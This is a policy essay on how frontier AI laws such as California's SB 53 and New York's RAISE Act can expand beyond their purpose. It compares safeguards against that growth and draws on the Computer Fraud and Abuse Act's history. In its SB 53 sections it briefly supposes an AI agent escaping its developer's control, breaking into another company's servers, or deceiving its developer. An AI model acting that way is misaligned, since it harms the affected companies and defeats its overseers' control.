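# Safeguards against scope creep in frontier AI laws

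## How a narrow AI law can grow, and six ways to limit it

A frontier AI law imposes duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models, usually to prevent catastrophic harm. Because one such model can write software, draft a contract and answer a question about virology, rules on the model affect all of those uses. California, New York and Illinois have enacted such laws, and the European Union's AI Act contains similar duties. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), by the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine laws, bills, codes and proposals and finds four duties common to all of them: write a safety framework, publish it, assess the model's dangers and take steps to reduce them. The American texts typically count harm as catastrophic only above 50 or 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

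Frontier AI laws are a small share of AI legislation. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, count more than 1,200 AI bills in state legislatures in 2025, on subjects from deepfakes to biased decision-making software, and almost 150 of them became law. Sponsors of frontier laws usually present them as narrow, covering few companies, imposing few duties and addressing only the worst harms. People disagree about whether such a law will stay narrow and whether it should. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, says that a law with too broad a scope puts fairly harmless models under needless rules, while one with too narrow a scope misses dangerous models.

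### Four kinds of scope creep, and the opposite failure

Scope creep is the growth of a law beyond its original purpose. The law can come to cover more parties, impose more requirements or address more harms, or officials can use its powers in new ways.

Coverage growth brings more companies or models under the law, as when a threshold that covered five developers in its first year covers five hundred in its tenth. Duty growth requires more of the companies already covered, as when a legislature adds a yearly outside audit to a duty to publish a safety plan. Purpose growth applies the law to harms its drafters did not have in mind, as when a regulator uses a statute on extreme risks to police ordinary chatbots. Growth in the use of powers requires no change to the law's text. In June 2026, according to CSIS, the federal government used an export control directive to block non-US citizens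 from two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. It thus used a power over what leaves the country to control who may log in to a service.

Under-coverage is the opposite failure, in which the law no longer reaches the models or conduct it was meant to reach. The EU's duty to report serious incidents may already be an example. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) points out that the duty depends on a single definition. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public library of software packages, and has not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal. Uncertainty over what the definition covers may be part of the reason.

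### How growth happens

A narrow AI law grows most visibly through amendment. On December 7, 2026, a California legislator introduced AB 1, a bill to strengthen SB 53, the state's year-old frontier law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, endorsed it for bringing SB 53 "closer to what it should have been in the first place." A critic could fairly take that as proof that supporters saw the first law as a starting point for stronger rules. But amendments are made in public by elected officials who can lose their seats over them, and they can also narrow a law. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and by the following March amendments had dropped its coverage of distilled models, which are smaller models trained on a larger model's outputs.

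Agency rulemaking can expand a law less visibly. Legislators cannot foresee every case, so they let a regulator define terms and fill in details, and the regulator can change its interpretation of its own authority while the statute stays the same. Gersen's *Designing Agencies* (2011) notes that the US Food and Drug Administration maintained for many years that it had no power over tobacco, then claimed that power under the same statute. The Supreme Court rejected the claim in 2000.

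Courts can also broaden a law. In the early 1970s federal judges read the Clean Air Act of 1970 to require that air already cleaner than the national standards stay that way. Many in the coalition behind the law had not expected this policy, and Congress never managed to undo it.

The last way a law can grow requires no decision by anyone. Most frontier laws use a compute threshold, which means they apply to models trained with more than a set number of operations (10^26 in the US laws, 10^25 in the EU). The threshold stays fixed while computing gets cheaper. If the price of computation halved every two years, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $3 million in ten years, and many ordinary companies could afford to cross the threshold. The investor David Sacks made this complaint in October 2026 about a draft federal bill that Anthropic was circulating with a threshold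 of 10^25. He wrote that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley," in a post carried by 24/7 Wall St. as *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

The same fixed threshold can also miss dangerous models. Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, list three developments that can put a dangerous model below it: more efficient training methods, distillation, and models that do more of their computing when they answer than when they train. They think a threshold could burden large models that have proved harmless while missing small ones that are dangerous. Callander and Krehbiel, who model this kind of drift mathematically, conclude that legislatures could in principle neutralize it but rarely do, because whoever controls the agenda can extract something from the losing side in exchange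 for a fix.

### Why legislatures try to bind the future

A legislature unhappy with how its law has grown may not be able to restore the original scope. McCubbins, Noll and Weingast made the best-known argument for this in *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy* (1989), which extended a theory they had first published in 1987. Their argument centers on a small model of bargaining.

For example, suppose strictness runs from 0 to 10, and the House wants 2, the Senate 5 and the President 8. They agree on 5 and hand the law to an agency, which enforces it at 7. The House and the Senate pass a bill to restore 5, but the President prefers 7 and vetoes it. The agency can choose any level between 2 and 8 without being overruled, because at least one of the three will prefer it to the original deal. Now suppose the agency enforces the law at 10. All three want a correction, but the President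 will accept nothing below 6, because anything lower is further from 8 than 10 is. The new bargain therefore lands between 6 and 8, stricter than the original deal, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

McCubbins and colleagues concede that the result assumes a single round of play, and that repeated dealings complicate it. They conclude that lawmakers must constrain an agency before it acts. Lawmakers who can say exactly what outcome they want should write it into the statute. If knowledge is changing too fast for that, they can control the agency's procedure instead. Requiring an agency to announce a rule, take comments and build a written record slows it down, and gives affected groups time to raise a "fire alarm", the theory's term for complaints that prompt legislators to step in. The burden of proof also matters. A drug company had to prove its product safe before selling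 it, whereas a regulator had to prove a chemical dangerous before banning it. That difference shifted power between industry and its opponents before anyone looked at a particular product. Choosing such rules to favor the groups behind the law is known as "stacking the deck."

Their main case is the Clean Air Act. Congress failed to reverse the courts' decisions, so in 1977 it rewrote the Environmental Protection Agency's procedures to protect itself from further surprises. The new procedures required a fuller record and clearer reasons.

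It is less clear how well this works in practice. Gersen grants that procedures matter but doubts that they reliably produce the results their designers want. He cites Steven Balla's 1998 study of how a federal health agency set doctors' fees. Congress had meant the new payment system to help one group of physicians, but after taking public comments, the agency responded more to the physicians who stood to lose.

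Murray Horn and Kenneth Shepsle described a second kind of drift in a 1989 commentary on the McCubbins article. They pointed out that an agency kept obedient to the legislature will obey the next legislature too. They called the danger coalitional drift, in which a later majority overturns the law or redirects the agency. Tight control over the regulator limits the regulator's own drift but leaves the law exposed to a later majority, while insulating the regulator does the reverse. MacDonald and McGrath argue in *A Race for the Regs* that, to handle this, US lawmakers whose party holds both Congress and the presidency use deadlines to push agencies to issue rules before unified control ends. In a frontier AI law, a limit that binds only the regulator therefore gives no protection against a later legislature.

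The economist Robert Higgs added a theory of when government grows in his 1987 book *Crisis and Leviathan*. *The Political Economy of Crisis Opportunism* (Higgs 2009) restates it as a ratchet with five phases: normal times, expansion in a crisis, maturity, retrenchment and a new normal. In his account, interest groups block one another in ordinary years, but in a crisis the public demands that the government do something, and officials turn to plans they already have. Higgs describes the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 as mostly a collection of provisions the Justice Department had long wanted. Afterward the government gives back some of the new power but never enough to return to its old path, because agencies, precedents and changed expectations survive. His diagram is schematic, and nobody has measured the composite he calls the "true size of government", so the ratchet is better read as a pattern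 to look for than as a law of politics. AI policy has come close to this kind of expansion once. After Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos in April 2026, the White House considered requiring the most capable models to pass a government review before release. The order issued in June was voluntary, CSIS reports.

### Six devices

A narrow definition states in the statute whom the law covers, which models it applies to and which harms it addresses. It mainly limits expansion by agencies and courts, because it leaves them less to interpret. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose one version, in which the law covers large AI developers as companies and does not try to define dangerous models or uses.

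A threshold that must be updated is a number that someone has a legal duty to revisit, usually on a schedule. This keeps a fixed number from becoming outdated. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) say in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which the state's governor commissioned, that policymakers should be able to replace the metric as well as its value. But whoever does the updating gains discretion, so the law's scope can again grow through rulemaking, even though it no longer grows because the number is out of date.

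A sunset clause makes a law or power expire on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Of the six limits, it is the most direct reply to Higgs, because supporters of an emergency power must win a vote to keep it, instead of opponents having to win one to end it. The renewal vote also puts growth from every other route up for review at the same time.

A cost-benefit test requires a regulator to show that a new rule's benefits justify its costs before imposing it. It limits a law's growth through rulemaking by placing a burden of proof on the regulator, a method McCubbins and colleagues described.

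An if-then commitment is a duty that takes effect only after a stated trigger, such as a model reaching a dangerous capability. It guards against hurried amendment because lawmakers decide in calm conditions what companies must do if the trigger occurs.

A regulatory sandbox lets chosen firms test products under supervision for a limited time, with some rules waived or relaxed. It is meant to limit how much duties grow through rulemaking, because the regulator sees how a product behaves before writing requirements for everyone. Unlike the other methods, it loosens the law for some firms without changing the law's scope.

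### Three positions

Dean Ball, a policy writer who later joined the White House science and technology office, thinks a statute's wording hardly matters. In *The Political Economy of AI Regulation*, written while California's SB 1047 was pending, he argued that a regulator of AI models "almost guarantees" that many beneficial uses will be blocked or hindered in the long run. He expected this even from a well-intentioned statute, because of how the policy would interact with existing political and economic structures. He objects specifically to regulating models, and his later paper with Ramakrishnan proposes an alternative.

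The record so far does not test Ball's prediction well, because it covers fights over new bills and his prediction is about what happens years after a regulator is created. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, and none of the newer bills CSIS examined in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York revived its requirement that developers be able to shut a model down. Legislators removed compulsory outside evaluation from both SB 53 and RAISE before the bills were signed, though Illinois later made it compulsory. Gersen reports only mixed support for the idea that agencies try to expand their power. Some refuse it. The Environmental Protection Agency, for example, told the Supreme Court in a case decided in 2007 that it had no authority over greenhouse gases.

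Arnold and Bernardo argue that legislators can write limits on scope into the law itself. They want regular updates because they expect a law to miss its target without them, but they also take the fear of agency overreach seriously and draft against it. Their main tool is a purpose clause, statutory text that states what the law is for and so limits later changes to its scope. One of their sample clauses would let a regulator extend coverage only to the most advanced models to date in some domain, or to models that substantially raise the risk of a named harm. They would add fixed review dates, required evidence, exemptions for groups such as small businesses, and lighter duties for some of the companies still covered. However, a purpose clause restrains a regulator only if courts apply it, and a later legislature can delete it.

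Others worry more that a law will do too little. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, attacked the draft two days after Sacks had called it too broad. He judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival federal bill, and warned that passing it could prevent stronger rules while the risks keep growing. His complaint is more about how little the draft requires than whom it covers. It is compatible with Sacks's because a bill can cover too many companies and require too little of the few that matter. Safety advocates also said the draft would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported on October 20 that Anthropic would rewrite part of it.

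## California's SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws modelled on it

California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed one frontier AI bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and signed another, SB 53, in September 2025. New York then rewrote its RAISE Act around SB 53's definitions, and Illinois enacted a similar law, SB 315. These laws are a fair test of whether the narrow definition safeguards against scope creep, because New York copied California's definition of who is covered but chose different duties.

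### How SB 1047 became SB 53

SB 1047 would have regulated how developers behaved as well as what they disclosed. Its final text would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a "critical harm," such as a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that did $500 million of damage. Developers would have had to be able to shut the model down, hire an outside auditor every year from 2026, and report safety incidents within 72 hours. Companies that ran large computing clusters would have had to assess whether a customer meant to train a covered model. If a violation caused injury or damage, the fine could have reached 10% of the market price of the computing power used in training, or 30% for a repeat violation.

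Newsom objected that the bill's scope was both too broad and too narrow. In his veto message, he complained that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, and warned that smaller, specialized models might turn out to be as dangerous as the expensive ones the bill targeted. SB 53 requires much less of the developers of large systems, but it does little about small models because it still selects models by the computing power used to train them. The legislature acknowledged in SB 53's findings that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time."

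In its analysis of September 11, 2025, *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the bill "much narrower than its predecessor" and listed the latest concessions to opponents. These concessions narrowed earlier drafts of SB 53, in addition to what had already been dropped from SB 1047. They raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and removed whistleblower protection for contractors and a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. Developers also no longer had to publish risk assessments of models they use in-house. They send confidential summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services instead.

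Some of these changes reversed what the same committee had proposed two months earlier. Its July 2025 analysis recommended adding the $100 million revenue threshold, to spare small startups, and the audits, delayed until 2030 so that an auditing industry could grow. However, the final law broadened the definition of catastrophic risk, lowering the threshold from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries in the July draft to more than 50.

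The amendments also changed who could decide which developers the law covered. In the July draft, the Attorney General could redefine "large developer" by regulation every year from 2027. But if the Attorney General concluded that poorer developers, or developers well behind the frontier, posed a substantial catastrophic risk, the draft required a report to the legislature with a proposal. The Attorney General could not bring those developers under the law until the legislature passed a new one. By September, the amendments had removed the power to redefine the term and instead required the Department of Technology to write an annual report.

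### What each part of the definition leaves out

SB 53 applies to "frontier models," which must be foundation models, trained on broad data, general in their output and adaptable to many tasks. This requirement excludes specialized systems, so a model that only designs proteins would probably fall outside the law, even if its designs were dangerous.

The model must also have taken more than 10^26 operations to train. The statute, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward that total, so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by calling the last stage of training a modification. But a "frontier developer" must itself have used, or intend to use, that much computing power, so a startup that adapts another company's model with a little extra training is not covered. SB 1047 would have treated some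 of those startups as developers, once they had spent $10 million and used 3 × 10^25 operations on fine-tuning.

Revenue divides frontier developers into two groups. A developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before must write, publish and follow a safety framework. It must also publish summaries of its risk assessments when it releases a model. A developer below that threshold has lighter duties. It must report incidents, be honest about catastrophic risk, and provide a basic report on each model. The report covers matters such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses. Because the threshold depends on revenue, a company that has raised billions in investment but sold little has only the lighter duties. The section on fines covers only large frontier developers, so a smaller one that hides an incident breaks the law but faces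 no civil penalty under that section.

The definition of harm limits which dangers the law can address. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Because the harm must come from a single incident, a model that helped with a thousand separate frauds of $2 million each would cause $2 billion in losses without meeting the test. The July draft had also counted a "scheme, or course of conduct," which might have covered the frauds. Losses in the value of shares do not count either, so a model that set off a stock market crash would not qualify on that ground.

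Even a sufficiently large disaster meets SB 53's definition only if the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; commits, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evades the control of its developer or user. The committee's September analysis discusses deepfakes, election propaganda, lost jobs and the concentration of the AI industry at length, but none of these fits the definition. Neither does a cyberattack that a person directs with a model's help, although the July draft covered models that could "assist in a cyberattack." SB 1047's list of harms ended with a catch-all for "other grave harms" of comparable severity. SB 53 has no such clause, so it is much harder to expand the law's purpose without an amendment.

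Three exclusions narrow the definition further. The first covers risks from information that people can already find in substantially similar form somewhere other than a foundation model. A developer can't use this exclusion by pointing to a rival's chatbot, since that is also a foundation model. The exclusion follows advice from the governor's expert group to look at marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what search engines and libraries already allow. The other two exclusions cover the lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

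The drawback of so much trimming is clearest in the duty to report incidents. The July draft treated any theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) as a critical safety incident, but the enacted law counts a theft only if it "results in death or bodily injury." A developer would therefore not have to report a stolen frontier model until the theft led to injury or death. Nor would it have to report an AI agent that escaped its control and broke into another company's servers, unless the agent injured someone, caused catastrophic harm or deceived the developer in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. This is under-coverage because the legislature's stated aim in the findings was to alert the government to emerging dangers.

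SB 53's whistleblower provisions use somewhat wider definitions than the rest of the law. They cover foundation models generally, so safety staff at a frontier developer can report dangers from models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. They also count a theft of model weights as an incident even if it damages only property.

SB 53 also directs courts to construe it liberally to carry out its purposes, as SB 1047 did. Courts cannot lower the 10^26 compute threshold through interpretation, but they have plenty of room to interpret "meaningful human oversight," "materially contribute" and "evading the control." If courts ever broaden the law, they will probably do it through those phrases.

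### A review without power

The California Department of Technology, which oversees the state government's own technology projects, must report to the legislature by January 1, 2027, and every year after that. It advises on how the law defines which models count as frontier, which developers are covered and which of those are large, but it cannot change these definitions.

Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm's guide to SB 53, presents the review as a response to "scope creep," because more developers will cross the threshold as computing gets cheaper. The Assembly committee was at least as worried that better training methods will let someone build a catastrophically dangerous model with fewer operations. A review could address either concern by proposing to raise, lower or replace the threshold.

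The statute gives the department a target for each definition. "Frontier model" should apply to models at the frontier of development, for example, and "large frontier developer" to well-resourced companies. It also lists what the department must weigh:

- thresholds in federal law and international standards, adopting a federal definition where that suits the law's purposes
- the views of academics, industry, open-source developers and government bodies
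- whether a company can tell, before it trains or deploys a model, that the law will apply
- how simple the test is
- whether outsiders can verify the result

The committee expected that the department might recommend criteria based on what a model can do. But a developer cannot measure a model's abilities before training it, and an outsider may struggle to measure them afterward. Operations and revenue are easier to estimate before training and easier for an outsider to check. A department that follows its instructions will therefore lean toward keeping numerical thresholds, even if they become a worse measure of danger.

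The California Department of Technology took public comments on the definitions until June 1, 2026. The state's register of agency reports, California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, listed no report as of August 7, 2026, and no published draft has turned up since, so it is too early to know whether the department will favor a wider or narrower law.

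The legislature can ignore the department's recommendations. In *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, doubts that the department will be able to persuade lawmakers. It estimates that training methods double in efficiency every 16 months. If that continued for four years, a developer could match the abilities of a model trained with 10^26 operations using an eighth of the computing power, about 1.25 × 10^25 operations, and have no obligations under the law. The law would still cover older models that were less capable than many it did not cover.

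ARI (2025), an advocacy group that wants stronger rules, is less worried about the review, at least for California. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* argues that active state legislatures pass hundreds of bills a year and can probably fix a definition when they need to. Congress can take years to change a law even when most members agree, so ARI thinks a federal version would have to let an agency adjust coverage itself. An advisory report is a simple safeguard against an overreaching regulator, but it depends on lawmakers to act on it.

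### Purpose clauses, carve-outs and tiers

The July draft gave the Attorney General a power, later dropped, that resembled what two lawyers, Arnold and Bernardo, had recommended that spring. In comments that the Institute for Law & AI published as their own views and not the institute's, they wanted regulators to be able to update a law's coverage within limits set by a purpose clause. Such a clause can also direct the regulator to remove models, for instance those it confidently believes pose little or no risk to public safety. Only new legislation could have lifted the July draft's ban on adding poorer or less advanced developers.

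SB 53 as enacted keeps some purpose language in the targets it sets for the Department of Technology. Those targets guide only advice, not regulations, so they restrain very little. They might still matter politically, because a legislator who wanted to extend the law to small companies would have to explain why the department's instructions, and a finding about "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier," no longer applied.

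Arnold and Bernardo also offered ways to ease disputes over where to set a threshold. One is a carve-out, which excludes a group completely. They suggested considering one for open-source developers, which regulators could end if they showed that open models materially raised a specific risk, that milder restrictions would not be enough and that the new restriction was narrowly tailored. Another is tiers, which put lighter duties on some of the companies a law covers. A third is an exemption process, which releases a particular model later, perhaps because months of use have shown no sign of the danger or because hardly anyone still uses it.

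California's SB 53 adopted tiers, through its $500 million revenue line, but not the other safeguards. It has no general exemption for open-source developers and no way to exempt a model once it is covered. The second omission allows scope creep because, as long as the threshold stays at 10^26 operations, the law will cover every new model above it and keep covering the older ones, even after the frontier has moved far beyond that level.

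In arguing for updating, the two authors wrote that it was "notably absent" from SB 1047's final draft, apart from an adjustment for inflation. But the enrolled bill, the version that the legislature sent to the governor, required the state's Government Operations Agency to issue regulations updating the computing thresholds for training and fine-tuning by January 1, 2027, and every year afterward (LegiPlex, *California Senate Bill SB1047*, 2024). The Board of Frontier Models had to approve the regulations. If the agency missed its first deadline, the original thresholds stayed in force until it acted.

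Arnold and Bernardo were right about the bill's dollar figures. Inside Global Tech, a legal blog, noted at the time that the agency could adjust the computing threshold but not the cost threshold, which rose only with inflation. The bill covered only models that exceeded the computing threshold and cost more than $100 million to train, so the agency could not have extended it to cheaper models by lowering the computing threshold.

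SB 1047's $100 million cost test was a stronger barrier to expanding coverage than anything in SB 53. But as computing got cheaper, a run of 10^26 operations would eventually cost less than $100 million, and the bill would have stopped covering models of that size whether or not they were safe. SB 53 has no cost test, so cheaper computing brings more developers into its lighter tier, though the revenue threshold keeps most of them out of the heavier one.

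### What New York and Illinois added

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before SB 53 became law, and its version was broader than SB 53. According to the Reason Foundation, that version covered some smaller models that cost as little as $5 million to build. ARI says it also required reasonable safeguards and barred companies from releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 only after she and lawmakers agreed on changes. The law firm DWT reports in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) that she found the original obligations broad and not specific enough.

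The amendment to New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which the governor signed on March 27, 2026, repeals the 2025 article and replaces it with a new one. The new article uses the same thresholds, definition of catastrophic risk and safety framework contents as California's SB 53. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53, summer 2025 drafts | SB 53 as enacted | RAISE Act as amended |
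|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training threshold | 10^26 operations and $100 million in cost | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
| Revenue line | None | $100 million | $500 million for heavier duties | $500 million for heavier duties |
| Outside audits | Yearly from 2026 | Yearly from 2030 | None | None |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 15 days | 72 hours |
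| Top fine | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $10 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Who can change coverage | State agency | Attorney General | Legislature | Legislature |

New York went beyond California mostly in procedure. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has happened or learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. Large developers must register with a new office in the Department of Financial Services, renew the filing every two years and disclose certain owners. They must also pay a share of the office's running costs, a requirement that was not in California's law or earlier versions of New York's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

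California and New York differ more in who can add duties. California's Office of Emergency Services can accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule in place of the state's, which gives companies another way to comply without adding to their duties. New York's office can issue whatever regulations it needs to implement the act, and these may include "additional reporting or publication requirements," according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The office's power over coverage is much like that of California's Department of Technology. The statute sets the thresholds, and from 2028 the office can recommend changes in its annual report.

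Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). From 2028 it will require annual outside audits, a requirement that California and New York both dropped from their bills.

### Creep or policy

New York kept California's definition of which companies are covered but imposed more duties on them. Its coverage is slightly narrower, because IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* lists exceptions for academic research at the state's universities and for Empire AI, a research consortium. It is less certain that Illinois follows this pattern, since a law modelled on California's need not share its thresholds. Even if the definition stays the same, the number of companies it covers can grow every year as computing gets cheaper.

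A critic can call this scope creep, because California's law won acceptance as a light disclosure rule and two large states soon used it as a base for more. A company that operates in all three states has to meet the strictest version of each duty, so California's 15-day deadline makes little difference for an incident that must be reported to New York within three days. The audits support the critic's case even better, since opponents got them removed in California and Illinois then brought them back. ARI quotes Newsom as saying that SB 53 "does a little, not enough," which gives little reason to think he regarded its duties as final.

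On the other reading, legislators added these duties openly and on purpose. Government Technology reported that Hochul publicly described New York as building on California's framework to create a "unified benchmark." California's expert group had recommended independent verification before SB 53 passed, so audits were consistent with the law's purpose from the start. The California and New York laws still address the same catastrophic harms. Whether duties grew at all depends on the starting point. New York's amended law requires more than SB 53 but less than the RAISE Act of 2025, which barred developers from releasing unreasonably dangerous models. SB 1047 contained both the 72-hour deadline and the yearly audits, which states have since enacted in some form, but they have not revived its shutdown requirement or its ban on risky releases.

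The second reading fits the record better so far. Each addition went through a legislature, in public, and none expanded the law to cover a new kind of harm. But the critic is right that a narrow definition of who is covered did nothing to keep duties from growing. It may even have made them easier to add. Adding a duty for a handful of rich developers creates no new opponents, whereas extending the law to hundreds of startups would create hundreds, and every company below the threshold has a reason to leave it where it is.

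Reason Foundation likes SB 53's narrow scope and its reliance on disclosure, and calls it a better first step than the "heavy-handed" SB 1047. But it worries that the reports will become a formality, with large developers filing quarterly summaries even when nothing has changed. That complaint is overstated, since the statute lets a developer choose another reasonable schedule. It is harder to dismiss Reason's broader concern, which is that it expects legislators to turn to stricter measures if the state learns nothing from the reports. ARI makes a similar point from the other side. It says that nothing in SB 53 stops a company from publishing a framework that admits to doing almost nothing about catastrophic risk, and that the state has no systematic way to check whether companies keep the promises they make. If duties this light fail, legislators could respond by expanding the law.

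The next evidence will probably come from New York. The state's AI oversight office opened registration in November 2026, and a week later the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). Governor Hochul had said in September that the state could also require safeguards such as a "kill switch" (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). If the legislature passed that requirement, it would be another deliberate addition. The case for calling it creep would be much stronger if the office imposed it by regulation, because the office would have to stretch its general power to implement the act to cover a shutdown mechanism, which is neither a report nor a publication.

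## How the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act outgrew its narrow definitions

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is the main US federal law against hacking. Congress enacted the first version in 1984 to punish a few kinds of computer crime, but it now covers almost every device with a processor. Orin Kerr, a law professor who worked on computer crime cases at the Justice Department and later defended people charged under the Act, wrote in a 2010 article that "the law that began as narrow and specific has become breathtakingly broad" (quoted in the libertarian magazine Reason, 2012).

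California's SB 53 is too new to show whether a narrow definition lasts, but the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act has a four-decade record. Because the Act is a criminal statute that applies to everyone, rather than a set of duties for a few companies, it is better evidence of how definitions hold up over time than of how duties expand.

### A short list of crimes

The 1984 law created three offenses. Breaking into a computer to get classified information was a felony, while doing so to see someone's financial or credit records, or trespassing in a government computer, was only a misdemeanor. Podgor says in *Counterfeit Access Device and Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1984* that amendments followed because the law made so little conduct criminal.

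Even so, one of the three offenses was broader than the Senate wanted. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's 1986 report on the law (later filed by Oracle as an exhibit in *Oracle Corporation et al v. SAP AG et al* (2010)), Senators Mathias and Leahy complained that the government-computer offense could apply to an employee who released documents that the Freedom of Information Act required the government to release. On the next-to-last day of the 1984 session, the Senate had voted unanimously to narrow the offense, but the House never acted on the change, and the original wording became law as part of a spending bill.

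### Growth by amendment

In 1986 some people wanted Congress to write as sweeping a law as possible, because some states had no comprehensive computer crime laws. A congressional committee refused, preferring to limit federal law to cases with a "compelling Federal interest." The *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986* defined a "Federal interest computer" as one that the federal government or a financial institution used, or one of several computers involved in a crime that crossed state lines. The act created offenses of computer fraud and damage to data, both limited to Federal interest computers, and an offense of trafficking in passwords.

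The 1986 act also narrowed the law. To break it, people now had to act "intentionally" rather than "knowingly," which protected those who opened the wrong file by mistake. Congress exempted federal employees from the trespass offense when they misused their own department's computers, since the department could discipline them.

In 1994 Congress changed the damage offense to cover any computer "used in interstate commerce." The old definition did not cover hackers' attacks on a telephone switch in their own state, even if the attacks disrupted calls across the country. But the Senate Judiciary Committee (1996) acknowledged that the new wording had "inadvertently eliminated" protection for government and bank computers that were not used in interstate communications. The 1994 law also allowed some victims to sue.

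The 1996 amendments fixed the mistake by replacing "Federal interest computer" with "protected computer." The new term covered government and bank computers, plus any computer "used in interstate or foreign commerce or communication." Congress also expanded the offense of obtaining information, which had protected financial and credit records. It now protected any information on a federal government computer, and any information on other protected computers if the crime involved an interstate or foreign communication.

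NACDL's *CFAA Background*, a history by an association of criminal defense lawyers, points out that Congress did not say whether a computer had to be in interstate use during the crime or only in general. The looser reading covered every computer connected to the internet, so the law reached more computers as more people went online, without any vote in Congress.

The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 extended the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to computers "located outside the United States" if their use affected American commerce or communications. Congress set expiry dates for some of the PATRIOT Act's surveillance powers, but not for this change.

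In 2008 Congress expanded the definition of a protected computer from one "used in" interstate or foreign commerce to one "used in or affecting" it. In federal law, that phrase extends a statute as far as Congress's constitutional power over commerce allows. Kerr (2013), in *Written Statement of Orin S. Kerr*, told a House subcommittee that the new definition "appears to include all computers, period." The 2008 law also dropped the requirement that a theft of information involve an interstate or foreign communication.

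The statute's definition of "computer" excludes automated typewriters and hand-held calculators, which were reasonable exceptions in the 1980s. Kerr thought the definition could still plausibly include children's toys, toasters and coffeemakers.

A few people still read the definition as limited. According to Corey Varma's *What is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA)?*, a magistrate judge in Nevada concluded in 2012 that a video poker machine was not a protected computer because it was not connected to the internet. In 2020 Congress added voting systems to the definition by name, which would hardly have been necessary if everyone agreed that the law already covered all computers.

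### Growth by interpretation

The amendments changed which computers and information the law protected, but did much less to explain what conduct it prohibited. Congress never defined "access" or "without authorization," and Kerr (2003), in *Cybercrime's Scope*, said that nobody knew what either meant. The 1986 act defined "exceeds authorized access" as using permitted access to obtain or alter information that the person "is not entitled so to obtain or alter." This definition is circular, and the statute does not say what determines entitlement.

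That phrase replaced a longer one from 1984, which covered people who used their access "for purposes to which such authorization does not extend." The committee said it only meant to simplify the language. But Mathias and Leahy, writing about government computers in the same report, welcomed the end of liability based on purpose, which they called "one of the murkier grounds." Courts disagreed for the next 35 years about whether purpose still mattered.

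*United States v. Rodriguez*, decided by a federal appeals court in 2010, shows how amendment and judicial interpretation together expanded the Act. Rodriguez worked for the Social Security Administration and looked up information in its database for personal reasons, against office policy. In 1986 the committee had thought workplace discipline a better response to most misconduct of this kind. By 1996, however, it considered the lack of protection against government insiders a "gap," which that year's amendment closed by expanding the information offense. The court held that Rodriguez had exceeded his authorized access by breaking a written policy. Without the amendment, the information offense would not have covered the database, and under a narrower reading of the Act, his permission to use the database would have protected him.

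Private lawsuits also broadened the law. *Hacking into Federal Court* reports that after Congress allowed civil suits, claims against disloyal employees became the most common type of case under the Act. In *International Airport Centers v. Citrin* (2006), an appeals court held that an employee lost authorization to use his work laptop when he breached his duty of loyalty to his employer. Because the same words define the civil claim and the crime, an employer who won a lawsuit could also expand what prosecutors could charge.

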